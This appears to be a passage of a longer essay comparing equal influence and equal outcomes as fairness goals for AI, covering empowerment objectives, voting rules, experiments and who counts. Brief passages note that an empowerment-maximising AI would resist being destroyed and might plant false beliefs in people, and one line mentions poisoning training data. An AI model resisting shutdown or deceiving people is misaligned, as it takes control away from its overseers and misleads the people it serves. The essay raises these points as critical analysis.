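A later paper, *MPO* (2025), relates maximin training to a more common method that maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. If the weights always move to make the sum as small as possible, all the weight ends up on the group with the lowest reward, and the method becomes maximin training. *MPO* finds practical limitations in both methods and proposes combining models after training instead.

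### Equalizing power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that tries to keep everyone able to achieve a wide range of goals, instead of trying to learn what people want. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised version of this objective from axioms.

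The AI first estimates the probability *C* that a person would achieve each possible goal if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then calculates the person's power in bits,

*I* = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + …).

A person who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits. A person with four goals that each have a 50% chance of success has 0 bits, because the squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. Squaring gives more weight to reliable outcomes, and the 2026 paper also allows other exponents above 1.

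To combine people, the AI maximises

*P* = −log₂(2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …),

where *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets the aversion to inequality. If *ξ* = 1 and a person can choose among *X* certain outcomes, their term in the brackets is 1/*X*. The AI makes the sum of these terms as small as possible, so the objective ranks policies in the same way as the sum of −1/*u* in the table above. Someone who needed a hundred times the usual resources for each option would get about ten times as much as anybody else.

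This formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. Reducing somebody from two options to one raises their term from 1/2 to 1. If another person has two options, giving them more lowers their term by less than 1/2, however many are added, so it never makes up for the loss. But if two such people each go from two options to five, their terms fall by 0.6 in total, which outweighs the loss, and the AI would take away the third person's last choice.

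A larger *ξ* protects people against larger groups. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to *k* others with two options each can make up for the loss if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against eight billion others would therefore take a *ξ* of about 33, which brings the objective close to maximin. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

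Because the AI measures power by probabilities between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the sum by wanting something very intensely. But the comparison between people depends on the list of possible goals. If designers describe one person's possible goals in finer detail than another's, that person appears to have more options, so the AI gives them less help. The AI also counts every goal on the list equally, whether or not anyone has it. A man who wants only to live near his daughter gains nothing from a thousand other options, yet the AI would count him as powerful for having them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a later version could include beliefs about people's actual goals.

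In an analysis of simple cases, the AI usually splits resources equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with resources. Although the objective is meant to keep people in control, the AI would probably let them pause it but stop them from destroying it, since it could then no longer help them. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more.

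Nobody has yet shown that the AI would treat people equally in practice. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way. The grid had only one human, so the experiment did not test the aversion to inequality. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to later work.

### Equal approval of political answers

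*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) applies equal outcomes to a much narrower task, answering questions on controversial topics. Stray equalises approval rather than the AI's effect on votes, because an AI trained to equalise that effect by changing nobody's mind would have to hide good arguments or argue against them.

Under what Stray calls maximum equal approval, the AI should give the answer that the same percentage of each side of a dispute approves of, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray models this on Wikipedia's policy of neutrality. To measure approval, researchers would show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it. Since nobody could run a survey for every question, developers could train a model to predict the results.

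Suppose 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of one answer, 55% of both sides approve of a second, and 56% of the first side and 70% of the other approve of a third. Strict equality selects the second answer, although the third has more approval on both sides. Maximin selects the third. Stray asks for equal percentages but also describes the best answer as the one with the highest approval all sides can reach at once, which fits maximin better. Choosing the second answer would be levelling down, which is easier to defend here than with welfare because a gap in approval may be a sign that the answer is biased. Still, it is hard to see who benefits from an answer that both sides consider less fair.

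The method needs no scale of utility, because it only counts approvals. But a side can also be hard to please. Stray notes that partisans on a heated topic see bias even in careful reporting, and that the best answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. A side that approves only answers that lean its way can also pull the answer towards itself.

Each side counts equally, whatever its size, so a member of a small side has more influence than a member of a large one. Somebody has to decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and thinks the practical limit may be three to five sides. People who believe the earth is flat would usually not count as a side, but the AI might include their arguments when one of them is asking. An attacker could try to get a fringe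 view included by filling the training data with it.

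## Proofs and experiments that compare the two

Caiata and colleagues measure how much an AI loses of either equal influence or equal outcomes when it aims for the other. Their simple AI chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. Each option gives each person an average utility between 0 and 1, and the AI's policy is its probability of choosing each option.

### A score for equal voice

This work uses a strict standard of equal voice. A policy meets it if its probability can be divided into *N* equal shares, one for each of the *N* people, with each share going only to that person's favourite option. Someone with tied favourites may split their share among them in any way.

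Other policies get a score below 1. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability of option *j*, and let *y*ᵢⱼ be the part of it assigned to person *i*. The score is the largest possible sum of all the *y*ᵢⱼ, provided that each person's parts total at most 1/*N*, the parts of each option *j* total at most *p*ⱼ, and people are assigned parts only of their favourites.

In the three-person case, equal outcomes gave A and B one half each. The person who wants B should have one third, and B's half covers all of it. The two people who want A should have two thirds between them, but A has only one half. The score is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. A majority vote, which gives A everything, scores 2/3.

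Equal voice guarantees each person at least 1/*N* of the most utility that any policy could give them, because their share goes to their favourite policy. With eight billion people, this guaranteed minimum is almost zero.

When people have several favourites, equal voice can also be wasteful. If one person likes A and B equally and another likes only B, a policy that gives each option one half still meets the definition of equal voice, since the first person's share may go to A. But if the AI always chose B, both would always get a favourite. Caiata and colleagues exclude such waste with a test they call the procedural core, which a policy passes if no group can object to it. A group that makes up a fraction *f* of the people can object if, under some other policy, *f* times each member's decision share would be at least that member's current share, and greater for at least one member. In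 the example, the two people together (*f* = 1) can object because always choosing B raises one decision share from 1/2 to 1 and leaves the other at 1. Caiata and colleagues prove that maximizing the product of everyone's decision shares always gives a policy that passes the test, and that every policy that passes gives people an equal voice.

### How far the designs can conflict

One example proves that no policy can always provide both equal voice and equal outcomes. Among *N* people, one gets a utility of *M*, between 0 and 1, from their favourite option and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from the same second option and nothing from the rest. Under equal voice, the AI chooses the lone person's favourite with probability 1/*N*, so that person has a utility of *M*/*N* and everyone else has (*N* − 1)/*N*. Equal outcomes require that probability to be 1/(1 + *M*). The earlier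 case in which the third person got only 1/2 from B is this example with *N* = 3 and *M* = 1/2. The example also shows that equal voice can conflict with the largest total utility, because the total is largest when the AI never chooses the lone person's favourite.

The designs don't always conflict. If two groups of the same size have opposite wishes of the same strength, giving each option one half satisfies both designs. The proof doesn't show how often conflicts arise or how large they are.

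Tang, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, calculate how much the worst-off person can lose under a fair procedure when people either like or dislike each project and want as much of the budget as possible to go to projects they like. Suppose *n* − 1 people like one project and the last person likes another. A rule that gives each group of like-minded people influence in proportion to its size puts 1/*n* of the budget into the last person's project, which is 2/*n* of the half it would get from an even split. That fraction is 2% with 100 people and one part in four billion with eight billion people. Tang and colleagues also prove that the result can be only slightly worse than this under the Nash product, which always gives the worst-off person at least 2/*n* − 1/*n*² of the best achievable minimum.

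Guaranteeing each person 1/*n* does not reduce what the worst-off person can get, since the policy that is best for the worst-off always meets that guarantee. The worst-off person's loss comes from giving larger groups more influence. Supporters of equal influence would probably accept this loss, since they think the number of people in a group should matter.

Some of the loss can come from poor coordination. Suppose *n* people all like one common project, and each also likes thousands of projects that nobody else does. If people divide their shares of the money evenly among everything they like, almost all of it goes to the private projects and each person's utility is about 1/*n*. If they all put their shares into the common project, everyone's utility is 1. People have equal shares in both cases, so designers who choose equal influence still have to help people find projects they agree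 on.

### Simulated populations

To test less extreme cases, Caiata and colleagues simulated 7,776 small populations, each with two to ten people and two to ten options. They generated people's rankings in several ways, from near-total agreement to pure chance. They then drew random utilities, mostly around 0.5, and matched them to each person's ranking. For each population, they found the best policy for each of six objectives and gave each policy three scores.

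The voice score is the one described above. The equality score is 1 minus the amount by which the average squared difference between pairs of people exceeds the smallest average any policy could achieve. The total score is total utility as a fraction of the largest possible total.

| Objective of the policy | Equal voice | Equality | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
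| Least squared differences | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Largest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Nash product | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gini index | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On average, the equal-voice objective reduced equality very little and total utility by 3%, while minimizing inequality reduced the voice score by a third and total utility by 14%. Caiata and colleagues conclude that equal voice achieves the best balance of the three. They add that voice scores varied widely between populations under every other objective, so a designer can't rely on another objective to produce equal voice.

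When nearly everyone had the same ranking, the equal-voice policy was almost identical to the policy that maximised the total and the one that maximised the Nash product. As disagreement grew, the voice scores of the outcome-based policies fell, except for the policy that minimised squared differences, whose voice score rose.

People who agree on which option is best may still benefit from it to different degrees. Suppose two people both prefer A, which gives them 0.9 and 0.6, to B, which gives them 0.3 each. An AI that minimizes differences would choose B, which neither prefers, and score 0 on voice. This is levelling down, and maximin would avoid it by choosing A. The least-squares policy therefore represents equal outcomes poorly, and the Gini policy is a fairer comparison. It scores 0.01 higher than equal voice on both equality and total utility, but 0.13 lower on voice. Whether that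 is a worse balance depends on how much a point on each scale matters, which the simulations can't determine.

Caiata and colleagues also used rankings from real people. They sampled 50 of 800 online workers who had each ranked four options, and gave a first choice a utility of 0.9, a second 0.63, a third 0.37 and a last 0.1. Equal voice scored 1.00 on voice, 0.99 on equality and 0.90 on total utility. On the same measures, minimizing differences scored 0.74, 1.00 and 0.80, and maximizing the total scored 0.38, 0.86 and 1.00. The last policy put everything on one option, so its voice score is the share of the sample that ranked that option first. The losses are larger than in the simulations, but this is a single sample, and the workers were ranking pictures by the number of dots in them, so their rankings were guesses about a fact rather than preferences about how to live.

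### What the scores leave out

A high equality score can still mean moderate gaps between people, because the score squares the gaps, which makes them look small. Even the policy that maximizes the total, which ignores equality, averaged 0.97. If perfect equality is possible, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.14 between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.97 to a gap of about 0.17. In the three-person case, equal shares leave one person with half as much as the others, and the equality score is still 0.93.

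Averaging over pairs also obscures what happens to a small minority. Suppose again that 99 people want A and one wants B. Under equal shares, the 99 have a utility of 0.99 each and the other person has 0.01. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include that person, so the equality score is 0.98. A majority vote leaves that person with nothing and also scores 0.98. With more people on the winning side, the score would be even closer to 1. A designer who cares about the worst-off person should look at that person's utility, which these scores don't show.

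The simulated populations were also fairly easy to treat equally. Nobody had hostile wishes, and nobody was systematically hard to please, because everyone's utilities came from the same distribution. With at most ten people, no minority could be smaller than a tenth of the population. In one twelfth of the cases, the design made everyone indifferent among all the options, so every policy got perfect scores. The results therefore suggest that equal voice has little downside when people differ only in which options they happen to like, but they don't show how large the downside is when some people need far more than others.

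One of Caiata and colleagues' proofs includes a case in which equal voice leaves one person much worse off. Two people, here called Kim and Lee, face options A and B. Kim gets 1 from A and 0.99 from B, while Lee gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Under equal voice, the AI chooses each option half of the time, so Kim gets 0.995 and Lee gets 0.5. If the AI always chose B, Kim would get 0.99 and Lee would get 1, so Lee loses a hundred times as much under equal voice as Kim gains. Maximizing the Nash product leads the AI to choose B every time, but Kim can then object under the procedural core, because Kim could have A, Kim's favourite, half of the time and now never gets it.

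Caiata and colleagues would accept this result. They hold that a good second choice can make up for lost utility but not for lost influence, so giving everyone an equal voice requires some inefficiency. That is easier to accept when the inefficiency is small. The policy is also very sensitive to small differences in Kim's preferences. If Kim came to like B slightly more than A, equal voice would have the AI choose B every time, and Lee's utility would double. An AI that slightly misjudged Kim's tastes could therefore leave Lee with half the utility that was possible.

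Equal voice can also leave the worst-off person better off than the Nash product does. In another of their cases, one option gives two people utilities of 0.4 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 0.6. Equal voice splits the probability evenly, so their expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.8. The Nash product gives the second option a probability of 11/12, so their expected utilities are 0.95 and about 0.63.

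A harder problem is that the voice score counts only favourites. In the earlier example, three people have different favourites and a compromise is worth 0.9 to each. If all three agreed to use their shares on the compromise, nobody's favourite would get any probability, so the score would be 0, the lowest possible. Caiata and colleagues deliberately make shares non-transferable in this way. But if influence means control, three people who each freely use a third of the decision have an equal voice, whatever they use it for. A moral parliament, or equal shares that people can trade, would count as procedurally equal by that standard but not by the voice score.

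An AI that aims at equal voice has to learn only each person's favourites, and Caiata and colleagues give a procedure for this. The AI keeps a range of plausible utilities for each person and option, and treats an option as a possible favourite until its range falls clearly below that of the best one. It also picks options at random, less often over time, to keep learning about all of them. Caiata and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the fraction of rounds in which the AI is wrong about somebody's favourites shrinks over time.

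The AI takes longest to tell apart options that a person likes almost equally. In their bound, with the settings they used for the 50 workers, halving the smallest gap between someone's favourite and another option multiplies the time needed by about seven. The AI would therefore spend most of its effort on distinctions like Kim's, which hardly matter to the person concerned. It would also learn by trying things out, which it can't do for decisions it can make only once.

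### A vote that serves the worst-off

Equal procedures can also serve egalitarian ends. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) studies scoring rules, which count every ballot the same. An option gets a fixed number of points for each first place, each second place and so on, and the option with the most points wins. One of these rules, the veto rule, gives a point for every place except the last, so the option with the fewest last places wins. Despite its name, the rule doesn't let any voter block an option.

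Armstrong and Mattei prove that, among voting rules that use only rankings, the veto rule becomes the best at maximizing the worst-off person's expected utility as the number of voters grows. Their main assumptions are that each person's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution, that nobody is indifferent between two options, and that the distribution has a smooth, positive density near its lowest value, so that very low utilities are rare but possible.

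The proof relies on the fact that, in a large population, the person who suffers most from an option has almost certainly ranked it last. The more people rank an option last, the more likely it is that one of them would find it terrible. Suppose 300 people rank three options, which get 90, 100 and 110 last places, and each person's utility for each option is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. A person's utility from their last choice is the lowest of three draws, so the lowest utility among 90 such people is the lowest of 270 draws, which averages 1/271, or about 0.0037. With 110 last places, the average is 1/331, or about 0.0030. Choosing the option with the fewest last places therefore gives the worst-off person slightly more utility on average.

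The difference is tiny and shrinks as the population grows. With four times as many voters, the veto rule's expected advantage over another scoring rule falls to about an eighth. In this model, every option will have somebody in a huge population who hates it, so no rule can do much for the worst-off person. The theorem is also about averages over random populations and guarantees nothing about any particular one. With only two options, the one with the fewest last places also has the most first places, so in the three-person case the veto rule is the same as majority rule and leaves the third person with nothing. A united 51% also violates the assumption of independence, which Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge is far from reality.

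Their more general result, that the best number of points for each place depends on what the vote is meant to achieve, may be more useful to designers. Suppose there are three options with evenly spread utilities, and a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0. A second place should then be worth 1/2 to maximize total utility, 2/3 in a large population to maximize the product of utilities, and close to 1 to help the worst-off. All these rules treat voters alike, so designers can't use "give everyone an equal vote" to choose between them and may have to compare their outcomes instead.

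Armstrong and Mattei also study scoring rules that draw the winner by lot, with each option's chance proportional to its points. If voters' utilities are independent and no option is special in advance, random dictatorship is the best of these rules for total utility, for the product of utilities and for the worst-off person. In this model, then, a designer who wants a lottery that nobody can manipulate doesn't have to choose among these aims. But in simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, rules with a lottery did much worse than rules without one. When the simulated voters preferred options close to their own position, as people often do in politics, drawing from everyone's top few choices was sometimes better than drawing from their favourites alone.

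### Voting on how to share

All these results take people's utilities as given. Experiments with people can show what they choose when a fair procedure lets them decide how to distribute something.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They trained an AI to design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. Groups of four played a game for real money. In each round, every player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee divided it among the players. One player always received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same number, between 2 and 10.

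The obvious ways to divide the fund all had drawbacks. If the referee divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player does better by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what others contribute. Contributions fell steadily under this rule. If players get back 1.6 times what they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the rich player stays rich. The referee could also pay players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. Suppose players with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins contribute everything. The fund grows to 25.6 coins, and each player gets 6.4. The poorer players gain a lot, but the rich player would have done better to keep the 10 coins, and rich players did hold back.

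Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the AI to win the votes of these simulated players. The scheme it found paid people mainly by the fraction they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. New players then tried this scheme and a rival, and voted on which to play again. The AI's scheme won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against equal division, 61% against returning what each player had earned, and 55% against paying by the fraction contributed. In the most unequal groups, it won 47% against this last rival, which is not reliably different from half. It also won 63% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

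People with equal votes preferred a scheme that reduced inequality but also rewarded effort. They didn't choose equal division, but equal division also made the group poorer in this game. Each scheme's chance of selection equalled its share of the group's four votes. This is a form of random dictatorship, and it gave players no reason to vote tactically.

The experiment also shows why a majority may treat a minority well. Koster and colleagues trained another version of the AI on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. When real people played, the rich player responded by contributing less, which left everybody worse off, and 57% of players voted for the original scheme. The majority needed the rich player's coins, but a powerful AI could leave a majority needing nothing from the minority, as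 in the case of the united 51%. Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections into the AI's objective.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

Rawls thought that people would choose fair principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society. He expected them to give priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever gave the largest total welfare.

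*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, and some positions had far more trees than others. Participants chose between an AI assistant that helped the most disadvantaged and one that collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. They chose either behind the veil, without knowing their own position, or after being told it. The other three group members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

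In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the original study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high as for people who knew their position, but the study had only 239 participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 38. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of the people who knew their position had chosen to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil.

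The exception was a study that called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. It found no statistically significant difference. Perhaps the words "most disadvantaged" had made people think about fairness. But this study had only 235 participants, and another of similar size found a barely significant effect, so chance could also explain the result.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices, by giving them new positions after the harvest and asking them to choose again. One of the large studies looked at people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now have gained by switching. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and now stood to gain by switching, only 29%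 kept their choice. This pattern fits Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's.

In the original study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in people's choices behind the veil, which suggests that they weren't simply insuring themselves against a bad position. Whether they mentioned fairness in their explanations accounted for 51%, though that figure may be inflated, since people often explain a choice in words that suit it. Participants who knew that the rest of their group were bots also tended to help the worst-off from behind the veil, although no one else could benefit. So concern for other people can't be the whole explanation.

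These participants used a procedure that treats everyone alike, and they often chose unequal amounts of help to make results more equal. This is some evidence that the two designs can work together, with people choosing the AI's objective fairly and the AI then pursuing it. But the study didn't offer equal influence over the assistant as an option, and each participant chose alone, without having to reach a decision with people who disagreed.

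### Being heard

Neither experiment tested whether people value influence apart from what it brings them. Caiata and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, and a 2001 survey of voters by the economist Paul Anand, as evidence that people care about a fair process even when it leads to a worse result. They retell a story from Lind and Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The court dismissed her case, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because the judge never listened to the evidence she had brought, which she thought was compelling.

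The story counts against an AI that gives people exactly what is good for them without asking. It is weaker evidence for equal voice as the score measures it, because the woman wanted the judge to hear her argument, not a share of the verdict. An AI that aims at equal outcomes could listen to everybody and explain its decisions, and that might satisfy most people who feel as she did. An AI could also infer everyone's favourites from their past behaviour and give each person exactly 1/*N* of the probability, which would earn it a perfect score for equal voice even though it had listened to no one.

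## Who is counted, and protection for those left out

An AI can give each person exactly 1/*N* of the probability only if somebody has decided who the *N* people are. Outcome equality needs the same list, because the AI can't make results equally good for everyone without knowing who that includes. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the problem of standing and argues that designers have to settle it before the AI starts, because even a vote on who may vote requires an existing group of voters. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

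The choice of whom to count can matter more than the choice of rule. In the three-person case, two people want A and one wants B. If the designers also count two children who want B, a majority vote switches from all A to all B, and equal shares raise B from one third to three fifths. Equal outcomes still give each option half, because B already had a supporter. If the designers instead add one child who wants a third option, C, the majority vote still gives A everything, equal shares give C a quarter, and equal outcomes give C a third.

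Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. A person's weight could also vary with age. Marginal Revolution's *Age-Weighted Voting?* (2019) quotes a suggestion by the philosopher MacAskill to give voters aged 18 to 27 six times the weight of voters over 67, with steps in between. Everyone who lives long enough would have the same total voting weight over a lifetime. But an AI that settles the future in one decision would weight each person at only one age, so the differences would not even out over their lifetimes.

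### Everyone now alive

CEV counts every living human equally. In 2004, Yudkowsky rejected counting only the people who build or fund the AI, arguing that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Arbital's article on CEV adds that people won't easily agree to leave someone out. Alice, for example, can't easily persuade Carol and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated wishes and ignore Bob's, unless they expect her wishes to be closer to their own than Bob's are. They may as well agree to extrapolate everybody's wishes.

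The article also explains why CEV leaves out other mammals. If people would decide on reflection that animals' wishes should count, CEV's result will include that decision, whereas counting them from the start could make a mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be alarming. In the article's example, animals outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Finally, people who don't care about animals may think it unfair to give animals votes, when people who do care can use their own influence to protect them.

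The article admits that the worries about mistakes and alarming wishes would equally justify counting only the contributors. Its reason for counting other people but not animals is political, since other people can support the project, permit it or get angry about it, and animals can't. The article treats aliens and the dead in the same way. Some of the dead contributed, including the mathematician I. J. Good, but the living can decide to include them later, and the dead can't object in the meantime.

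This reasoning is harder to apply to living people who are powerless. CEV includes young children and uncontacted tribes partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, but many chimpanzees will live in it too. The article's other reasons are that relatives might take offence and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. These are rather weak grounds for counting a toddler but not a chimpanzee.

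In the comments, a reader objects that people could argue for many other lists. A rich person could ask for weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist could ask for equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children could ask for weight for future generations. The reader doubts that any of these, or equal weight for the living, is a strong focal point. The reader adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, designers should give each person enough influence to keep them from fighting, and that nearly every researcher, investor and regulator would lose most of their influence under equal weights.

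The social theorist Jon Elster, quoted by Econlib, wrote in 1994 that the rich, the old, the educated, the nobility and men have all claimed to be superior, and that when many such groups compete, only counting heads can settle the matter peacefully. This gives the competing groups a good reason to accept equal weights among themselves, but no reason to count anyone who can't compete.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes a version of CEV that counts every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that counts only men. On reflection, men might want women to do as well as men do, but it would be wrong to make women's future depend on that. People's treatment of farm animals suggests that animals would have even less reason to rely on humans.

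Giving animals votes is difficult because there are so many of them. There are probably more than a million ants for every person. If designers thought ants had a one in a thousand chance of being sentient and reduced their votes to match, ants would still outvote people by more than a thousand to one. Under maximin the numbers wouldn't matter, but designers would have to compare an ant's life with a person's. Baum points out that nobody knows what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so humans would probably have to vote on their behalf, and designers would have to choose those humans. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, favours counting only intelligent beings that evolved and can form an alliance with people.

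### Copies and new people

Headcounts are a bigger problem when people can easily change them. Suppose 100 people share an AI and 100 units of resources, and each person gets a utility of 1 from each unit. Sixty want option A and forty want option B. One of the forty exists as software and makes a thousand copies of himself, who all share his wishes and count as people.

| Rule | Before copying | After copying |
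|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, 60 to 40 | B wins, 1,040 to 60 |
| Equal shares of resources | 1 unit each | 0.09 each; the copier and his copies hold 91% |
| Maximin, choosing between A and B | half each | half each |
| Maximin, dividing resources, if copies need as much as people | utility of 1 each | utility of 0.09 each |
| Maximin, dividing resources, if copies need a hundredth as much | utility of 1 each | utility of 0.91 each |

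Under maximin, copying a person doesn't change the result when the AI makes one choice for everyone, because a thousand people with the same wish count no more than one. Copying does affect how the AI divides resources, and the copies would get even more if they were hard to please.

Copying benefits only some of the people who do it. A copier who just wants a comfortable life ends up with 0.09 units, like everybody else, but one who wants to fill the world with temples can now use 91% of it, because his copies will help him build them.

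Older ways of changing the numbers are slower or more violent. Besides killing opponents, Baum mentions fertility policies and forced sterilisation. Past killings also affect who is alive to be counted. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, would be much more numerous today without genocide.

Designers could fix the list of people the AI counts as of a certain date, and have the AI keep counting the last known wishes of anyone on it who dies. After that date, nobody could gain influence by copying or killing people. But people born later would have no say, which is Hubinger's objection to dividing everything among those now alive.

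Another rule would make copies split their maker's vote and share of resources. The copier and his thousand copies would then have one vote between them, and nobody else would lose anything. This works well for votes but badly for resources, since each copy would have to live on about a thousandth of a share through no fault of its own. Designers could therefore also forbid anyone to create a mind without setting aside enough for it to live on. Applying the same rules to children would be harder, because most people would object to a law that let only those with enough resources become parents.

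An AI that pursues outcomes can also change who is on the list, since policies can affect which people exist and how many, as the legal scholar Adler (2012) points out. Neither maximin nor the plain total shows who belongs on it. Suppose the worst-off person alive has a utility of 60, and the AI could create a billion people who would have 50 each and be glad to be alive. Maximin rejects this because it lowers the minimum, while the plain total favours it and would still do so if everyone now alive had to lose a little.

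Moret warns that if an AI served all the beings it expected to exist after its action, it could create huge numbers of simple minds that were easy to satisfy, and neglect everyone else. The AI Moret proposes follows the beings that exist at each moment and adds new ones once they exist, so the beings already counted decide who is added. Moret expects them to foresee the danger and avoid it. But a united 51% could foresee it and still approve a million copies of each of its own members, which would make its majority permanent unless each member's vote were split among the copies.

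### Artificial minds without a vote

Arbital's article considers a case in which equal influence among humans leads to disaster for artificial minds. In it, 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, wants a world where they have rights but may create and own artificial minds that can suffer. The people who built, funded or permitted the AI are among the 10% who find this appalling.

A moral parliament might not help, because in the article's hypothetical the 90% value owning such minds enough to outweigh even a strong minority. Personal vetoes and equal shares protect only those who have them. Equal outcomes among humans would not help either. If the artificial minds were counted, though, maximin would give them priority. In this case, whether they are counted affects them more than the choice between equal influence and equal outcomes.

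Nobody knows whether most people would want this on reflection, but factory farming shows that large numbers of people accept severe animal suffering in exchange for modest benefits. Moret adds that artificial minds would be especially exposed because they may be easy to copy, may be unable to resist, and may suffer without anyone being sure that they do. The danger exists even without cruelty. Baum suggests that farm robots that learned their values only from humans could treat animals worse than farmhands do now, if managers' indifference replaced the sympathy some farmhands feel.

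### The three-stage check

Yudkowsky's proposed answer, in Arbital's article, is for the AI to start by extrapolating everyone's wishes as usual. If anyone's extrapolated self worries about a later check, the AI removes that worry so that the threat of rejection can't influence the result.

The AI then extrapolates the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each contributed. This extrapolated will can approve or reject the plan but can't amend it. Its task is to judge whether the plan is too horrible to allow, so it must ignore the possibility that rejection would lead to something the contributors would prefer. If it approves, the AI carries out the plan.

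If the plan goes against the contributors' will, the AI extrapolates everyone's will again, this time leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. The AI then checks the new plan against the contributors' will in the same way. If that plan fails too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

The article defends the filter as poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it acceptable for the powerful to ignore others can hardly complain when the contributors ignore them. It defends the shutdown by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

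The check uses extrapolated wishes because people's present opinions might block moral progress. In the article's example, ancient Greeks who inspected the plan would be horrified that it included no glorious deaths in battle. Keeping the plan from the contributors also avoids tempting them to replace it with one of their own.

The procedure does not give people equal influence. A thousand contributors are one eight-millionth of humanity, so a proportional veto would let them block that fraction of the options, but here they can block everything. Weighting them by contribution also gives funders more power, much as the rich person in the reader's comment wanted. Still, the power to reject a plan is much smaller than the power to choose one. As long as the plan passes the check against the contributors' will, everyone has had the same influence over it, and the check can get the contributors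 only a filtered plan or no plan. How far this departs from equality depends on how horrible a plan has to be before they reject it.

Designers could make the check more equal by choosing reviewers at random from all of humanity, but it would then no longer protect the artificial minds. If 90% of people favour the plan, the chance that most of twelve random reviewers would reject it is about 1 in 20,000. The check protects the artificial minds because the contributors have disproportionate power and happen to care about them, and if they didn't care, the plan would pass.

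Someone might treat every human kindly and still want to own artificial minds. The filter discards that wish only if "others" includes artificial minds, so the designers still have to decide whom to count. It is also unclear whether the filter removes only a person's selfish wish, leaving them an equal say on everything else, or removes the person entirely. If it removes whole people, the remaining 10% have ten times their original influence.

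### Fixed rights and people who care

Designers could instead give the AI a limit that no vote can remove, such as a ban on making any mind suffer against its will. This would preserve equal influence better than the three-stage check, because the limit applies to everyone and nobody has a special power to lift it. It would also protect artificial minds from contributors who don't care about them, if the designers cared enough to include it.

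Rights of this kind also avoid the problem of copying. Giving a thousand new minds a right not to be tortured takes no votes from anybody, while giving them a right to resources leaves less for others. A participant in LessWrong's *Open Thread, February 15-29, 2012* (2012) similarly argues that future beings are entitled not to be tortured but not entitled to be brought into existence. This distinction lets designers protect any being that comes to exist without counting every being that might.

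But somebody has to write the rights, and a clever AI may find gaps in them, as Bob's Advocate did when it designed OldSteve. Rights can also be worded too broadly. A duty to prevent suffering, rather than just a ban on causing it, might require the AI to stop every predator. And if the ban covered every program with the slightest chance of being sentient, people might be unable to use most computers. The contributors' check could catch a horror that nobody had thought to forbid, so designers might want both the rights and the check.

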